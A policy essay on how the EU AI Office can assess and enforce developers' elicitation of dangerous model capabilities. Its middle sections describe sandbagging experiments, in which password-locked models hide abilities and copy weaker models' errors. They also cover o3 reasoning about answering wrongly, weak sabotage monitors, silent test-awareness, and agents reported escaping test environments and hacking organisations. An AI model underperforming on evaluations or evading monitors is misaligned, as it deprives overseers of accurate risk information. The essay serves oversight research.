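| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects every run, such as a missing command line, but they are a poor test for occasional faults. If all five are clean, spurious failures could still affect up to 45% of runs at the usual 95% confidence level. If one of the five is faulty, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 72%, so the AI Office would know that a fault existed but not whether it was common enough to matter.

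The rule works better when the same fault affects several evaluations. If a provider uses one scaffold for ten evaluations and it breaks in 5% of runs, the AI Office receives 50 samples and has a 92% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Sampling only from failed runs would also help, because spurious failures can't occur in successful ones. If the model fails half its runs, a fault that affects 20% of all runs affects 40% of the failures, and five randomly chosen failures would include at least one affected run 92% of the time. The Code doesn't require providers to sort samples this way, but it does require them to provide a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks, according to the text reprinted as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Using the table as a rough guide, the Office could reasonably request 59 samples for a test that decides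 whether a model is below a threshold, and a provider that kept its logs could supply them in minutes.

### Logs of what the developer tried

Transcripts of the final runs show only the setup the developer settled on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final testing, so readers can reconstruct the order of events.

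This record is probably the best evidence of effort, because an outsider can see whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. An outsider can also use it to spot selective reporting, for example if a discarded scaffold scored higher than the one in the system card. Good evaluation software produces most of the record automatically, so keeping it takes little work.

However, the developer writes and stores the log, so it could leave runs out. An auditor could compare the log with the developer's computing bills or server records, which are harder to edit. Even a complete log won't include techniques the testers never thought of.

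Signatories to the Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. That is long enough for someone to compare an old test with what people later got the model to do. The requirement doesn't clearly extend to the raw logs.

### Plans made in advance

Pre-registration means filing a date-stamped plan for a study before collecting the data. Medicine and psychology use it to stop researchers from changing their methods until they get the result they want. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Office, adapt it to AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Under their protocol, evaluators set out their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and register the plan publicly or in confidence. After the test, they file a report that explains every departure from the plan.

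Carro and colleagues don't forbid departures from the plan, which makes the idea workable for elicitation, because testers can't know in advance which prompts will help or which tools will break. Testers can still commit to the threshold, a minimum set of techniques, a maximum budget, a stopping rule, and the tasks they will hold back for the final score. Fixing the threshold early would have settled some of the arguments about Google's and OpenAI's results. It would also fit Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers declare and justify their assumptions, since a developer would have to do so before it knew the score.

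A developer could cheat by running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers or an oversight body comment on the plan and require changes. A developer that had already finished its tests would then have to repeat the work or be found out, even if the change was small.

Registering an elicitation plan in advance is useful only if someone competent reads the plan and objects to any weakness before testing starts. An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing, and it can register a weak test, follow the plan exactly and report a low score. Drug trials mostly don't have this problem, because a drug company usually hopes to find an effect and registration protects the public against false positives.

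### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. The summary covers who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. Evaluators also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations for each item. An audit card covers the people involved and their independence in more detail than STREAM does, but has less detail about settings such as token limits.

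Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 to 2 points. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. Thirteen reports contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about integrity. None of the reports by the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and AISI scored any points for integrity. The reports predate the Code, so practice may have improved.

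An audit card takes perhaps a few hours to fill in. It can show that a team had three days, no helpful-only version of the model and a fee from the developer, but not how good the team's work was. Staufer and colleagues say so explicitly, and under their scheme a report that explains why nobody reviewed it gets full marks for that item. For elicitation, the card is mainly useful for estimating *d*, the chance that this team would have found a hidden ability.

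### Testing the testers

Researchers can estimate that chance more directly by hiding an ability in a model and seeing who finds it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong coding model to imitate the bad code of a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code. They used the password to measure what each model could do, then tried to recover that performance without it.

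Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the answers were long, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way of grading answers, often worked too, but less reliably. Poor examples limited the recovery, no matter how many the researchers used. This is a concern for dangerous capabilities because testers may have no good example of an attack that no human has managed.

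Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to reach in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some using circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the abilities of both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that testers should fine-tune whenever they can.

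Later work supports that advice and gives less reason to trust prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models, two of which were set up to perform below their ability on some tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the blue team, which had to identify the two underperforming models.

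Given 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and examine their internal activity, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two models that were hiding capabilities and accused all three honest models of doing so. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

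However, training on one correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in both models that were hiding abilities. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so the blue team still couldn't tell which models were hiding abilities. Training on examples from other tests didn't work, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others. Reviewers should therefore train a model on the kind of task they care about.

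A reviewer judging elicitation wants to know whether the developer's score was too low, so restoring a model's performance matters more than finding out whether it was hiding its ability. If one good example raises the model's score above the threshold, the developer's score was too low, whether the model had been hiding something or had misunderstood what the test required.

In some ways, the blue team's task was harder than a real review would be. It had 240 hours for five models, or 48 hours each, while three reviewers working full time for the Code's 20 business days would have 480 hours for one model. The red team had also deliberately trained its models to deceive, which most developers wouldn't do. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. The contest also had only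 one blue team and a handful of models, too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

A regulator could still use the method as an examination. It could have a reviewing team test several versions of a model, some with a planted ability and some without, and count how many of the planted abilities the team unlocked. Medical laboratories prove their competence in a similar way, by analysing samples whose contents the examiner already knows. The team would not have to reveal its techniques, so the regulator could also examine a developer's own testers without learning their trade secrets. The exam would cover only part of the job, because it would test skill at uncovering abilities but not at building scaffolds that extend them. Planting the abilities would also require training access to the model.

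### Why a clean transcript is weak evidence

Reading transcripts works best when a model writes down why it is underperforming. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. Underperformance is much harder to catch when the model doesn't write down a reason. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the red team trained models to hide their abilities by copying the answers of a real weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked like genuine ones.

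Recent models may also leave little evidence of sabotage for a reader to find. OpenAI's monitor caught less than 11% of the answers that GPT-6 Astra sabotaged on instruction. If a model sabotaged 20% of its runs and an outside reader recognised 11% of those, the reader's chance of noticing any sabotage in five transcripts would be about 11%, compared with 67% if they recognised every sabotaged run.

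A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Evaluators can count the transcripts in which it mentions this suspicion, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Transcripts are therefore good evidence of broken tools and refusals, but they can't establish that a model was trying its best. Training is the only remedy that has worked consistently in these experiments, and most outside evaluators haven't had permission to train the models they test.

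### How much access is enough?

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, as of late 2025, OpenAI had given outside testers a helpful-only version of GPT-5 for at most three continuous weeks. Google DeepMind turned off its safety filters for outside testers and gave them up to five weeks, but didn't name the testers and wrote the reports itself. xAI reported giving unnamed testers a helpful-only version for more than five weeks. None of the arrangements described included fine-tuning. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed no outside testing.

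In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed an access level for each of the three standards that can count as "appropriate" under the Code:

| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2: state of the art | Level 3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers, chain of thought, helpful-only version, filters off | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, and the probabilities of each token | Adds internal activity and custom training methods |
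| Information about the developer's own tests | Brief assertions about results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

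Charnock and colleagues treat Level 1 as the minimum under the Code, but Level 2 seems the more natural minimum for elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and after the experiments with hidden abilities, it is hard to see how a team could reach that standard without fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly within developers' reach, since companies have offered parts of it before.

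Charnock and colleagues' access levels suit reviewing a developer's elicitation less well than repeating it. A reviewer needs the transcripts and full internal reports, which only Level 3 provides, but may not need access to the model's internal activity. Companies may mix levels under the proposal, so a reviewer could combine Level 2 access to the model with Level 3 information. Charnock and colleagues caution that they worked from public information and that the Code can be read differently. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only a week, which is less time than even Level 1 provides.

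Developers have serious objections to deeper access. An evaluator with a helpful-only version could misuse it, and records of how testers got around the safeguards would be useful to attackers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. People who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising this access takes staff time just before a release. The model may also change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply to the final version.

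Charnock and colleagues answer most of the security objections with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises. Evaluators can fine-tune a model through a controlled interface without holding its weights. More advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models. These answers are convincing for fine-tuning and transcripts, but weaker for know-how, because evaluators can't unlearn the techniques they see. They also don't solve the problem of timing, which requires the developer to start earlier or release later.

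### Access, auditors or disclosure?

Lawmakers have so far taken different approaches. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, Illinois will add independent audits in 2028, and the Code gives outside evaluators access to the model.

The argument for disclosure is that it lets anyone check a developer's work. Glazunov and Brand were not appointed to audit Meta, but they could show that its setup was weak because Meta had published the test. Disclosure is also the cheapest option and the least likely to leak a model. However, it works badly for private tests. If a developer discloses that it gave its model one attempt at a secret set of virology questions, readers can criticise that choice but can't find out how the model would have done with ten attempts and some fine-tuning.

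People who want access rights, such as Charnock and colleagues, can cite that gap in support. Kirgis and colleagues similarly want developers to release transcripts by default and give independent evaluators restricted access to sensitive ones. But a developer that chooses who gets access can pick evaluators who are friendly or unskilled, and their failure to find anything will look like confirmation that the elicitation was good.

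Certification is meant to deal with that risk. Auditors would have to show that they were competent and independent before their opinion counted. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is a step in this direction. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access. The case for rules on independence is strong because few reports disclose who chose and paid the evaluators. Competence is harder to certify. If the certificate is based on a checklist of approved techniques, auditors may keep following the list after better methods appear, and small research groups that find new methods may not qualify.

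Disclosure and access mainly make it easier for outsiders to refute a developer's bad claim about its elicitation. Certifying auditors could make their failure to refute a claim stronger evidence for it, but only if certification tests whether they can find what a developer missed. An exam that asks auditors to find abilities planted in a model would test part of that skill, and examiners could update it as models and methods change. Outsiders without a certificate should still be free to publish scores higher than the developer's, because anyone can check a successful refutation by running it again.

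## What can the EU's AI Office do if it doubts a developer's elicitation?

The AI Office can demand the developer's records and test the model itself. The European Commission, of which it is part, can also require safeguards, have the model withdrawn or impose a fine. An outside researcher who gets a higher score than the developer did can publish it but can't make the developer test again. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced only requests for information, and no model evaluations, binding commitments or fines.

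### Dialogue first

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate, even though their duties had already applied for a year. In an FAQ on the change, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice". It plans to continue these dialogues and may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough.

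Talks with the developer suit many doubts about elicitation. In the earlier invented example, a company's model solved 8 of 100 hacking tasks without tools, 31 with a coding agent and 56 in the full test, against a threshold of 50. Suppose the company had run only the test without tools. An official who noticed this in the company's Model Report could ask for a rerun with tools, which might take a few days. But the talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have improved any developer's testing.

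The AI Office doesn't have to begin with dialogue, and it may be less patient with companies that haven't signed the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories increased trust and tells other providers to expect more requests for information.

### Demanding the records

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

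The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a wrong answer. A provider can object that the information isn't necessary, or give reasons for needing more time. If its lawyers send a misleading answer, the provider is still responsible.

The Commission could use this power to ask a provider why it stopped eliciting when it did, which the Code doesn't require the provider to explain. A good request would cover every scaffold, budget and fine-tuning run the company tried on the model, with the scores, and whether anyone at the company ever got a higher score than the one it reported.

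### Testing the model

After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under *Article 92* if the information it received was insufficient to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. A provider that had answered every question could contest the first ground, but this would not help it much against the second.

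*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the European Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and all the access that the provider's own employees have. With the weights, testers could fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators have seldom had permission to do.

Several smaller provisions also help with elicitation. The provider must remove any constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation. This wording gives the Commission a good argument for demanding a version of the model without refusals, though the regulation doesn't mention them. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, which matters when a single run may use 50 million tokens. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so the provider can't learn the test questions.

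The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by public procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or another AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people who are best at elicitation have recently worked with the leading companies. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude these experts, so the Commission can weigh their skill against their ties to the companies.

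A provider may object to an expert's independence or competence, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This should prevent a provider from rejecting an expert merely for being highly skilled at testing.

### Requiring changes

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties for AI models. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, it can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

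The first kind doesn't cover Article 55, which requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to have no direct power to order a company to redo its elicitation. It could run the test itself and then require safeguards based on the result, or fine the company for the original breach.

A provider can also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The commitments have to reduce a systemic risk, so a promise to retest a model with better tools might not qualify alone. The provider could combine it with a promise to restrict the model until the results are in.

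In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement, along with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Such measures would be the fastest response to a retest with alarming results, but they are less likely to stop a first release, because the full Model Report may arrive up to three weeks after release.

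*Article 94*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the same general procedural rights at these stages that EU market surveillance law gives other businesses. These include the right to receive reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, to respond before it is made.

### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. *Article 101* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a required measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information or access. The Commission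 must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, but may not show it to the provider.

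These rules make it awkward for the Commission to use one company's methods as evidence against another. If a rival's Model Report described a far better scaffold, the Commission could cite that report, but the accused company's outside experts would probably get to read it. Public research would be much easier to use.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose one. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. Signatories must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist.

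### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release, and how much access they give external evaluators. Other developers didn't receive these questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

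Of these questions, the one about external evaluators is the most closely related to elicitation. Press reports don't mention a question about how developers elicited their own models' capabilities, though the requests may have included one.

In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and hacked other organisations. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies requests about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

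According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could matter for elicitation, because testers who can't follow a model's reasoning will find it harder to tell whether it is sandbagging.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A case about poor elicitation would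 be stronger if the company had released the model, because the Code requires a full risk assessment before release.

A quick fine would be unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

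### Who would do the testing?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 wanted by the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. Their statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, also called for 200 people working on the Act overall.

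Testing one model a year from each of 15 providers would take about 16 full-time staff at a rough estimate, over 40% of the current safety team. This assumes that three people spend the Code's 20 business days testing a model for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which comes to 240 working days per model, or slightly more than one person's working year. The team also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and talk to providers, and not everyone in it will be an expert in elicitation.

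The AI Office probably has enough staff for a few targeted evaluations a year, but not for routine checks of every new model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Outside experts could add capacity, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups ask the EU to build up its ability to verify what providers report, including their evaluation results.

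### What the Commission would have to prove

To fine a provider for poor elicitation, the Commission would have to show that the provider infringed Article 55. Falling short of the voluntary Code isn't automatically an infringement. But once the Commission had shown that the tests fell below the Code's standard, the provider would have to show that its own methods were adequate.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In practice it would have to show that a better method was available at the time, that the provider used nothing as good, and that a competent team would have known this. It would also want evidence that the better method made a real difference on this model, though it doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

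The provider's records can't supply that evidence if it never tried the method, so the Commission would probably need its own evaluation. Suppose its experts test the invented company's model a year after release, with the latest tools, and the model solves 70 tasks. The company could reply that the tools have improved since its own tests. The experts should therefore also test the original version of the model with only the tools and budgets available at release. If that version solves 56 tasks, the result is good evidence of a breach. The score of 70 is more useful for requiring safeguards, which depend on what the model can do now.

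Failures to cooperate are much easier to prove, although the maximum fine is the same:

| What the provider did | What the Commission has to show | What the provider might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a request for information | A valid request and a missed deadline | Whether the information was necessary |
| Gave a misleading answer | The answer and a record that contradicts it | Whether the answer was really misleading |
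| Refused access to the model | A valid request and no adequate access | Whether the access it offered was enough |
| Elicited the model badly | A better method that the provider at least negligently left out | What the state of the art was at the time |

If the invented company had run the coding agent and told the Commission that it hadn't, a log showing the score of 31 would be enough to prove the statement false, without expert testimony about scaffolds. The log would be hard to find, which is one reason the AI Office's new whistleblower tool could be useful.

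The first fine connected with elicitation is therefore more likely to be for a bad answer to the Commission than for bad testing. But if the Commission pursued only bad answers, a company that never tested its model with a coding agent could truthfully say so and avoid a fine. To deter that, the Commission would have to bring at least one case about the testing itself. The best choice would be a case that doesn't depend on cutting-edge research, such as one against a company that sold a coding agent on the day it released the model but had tested the model without one. The company's own product page would show which tools were available.
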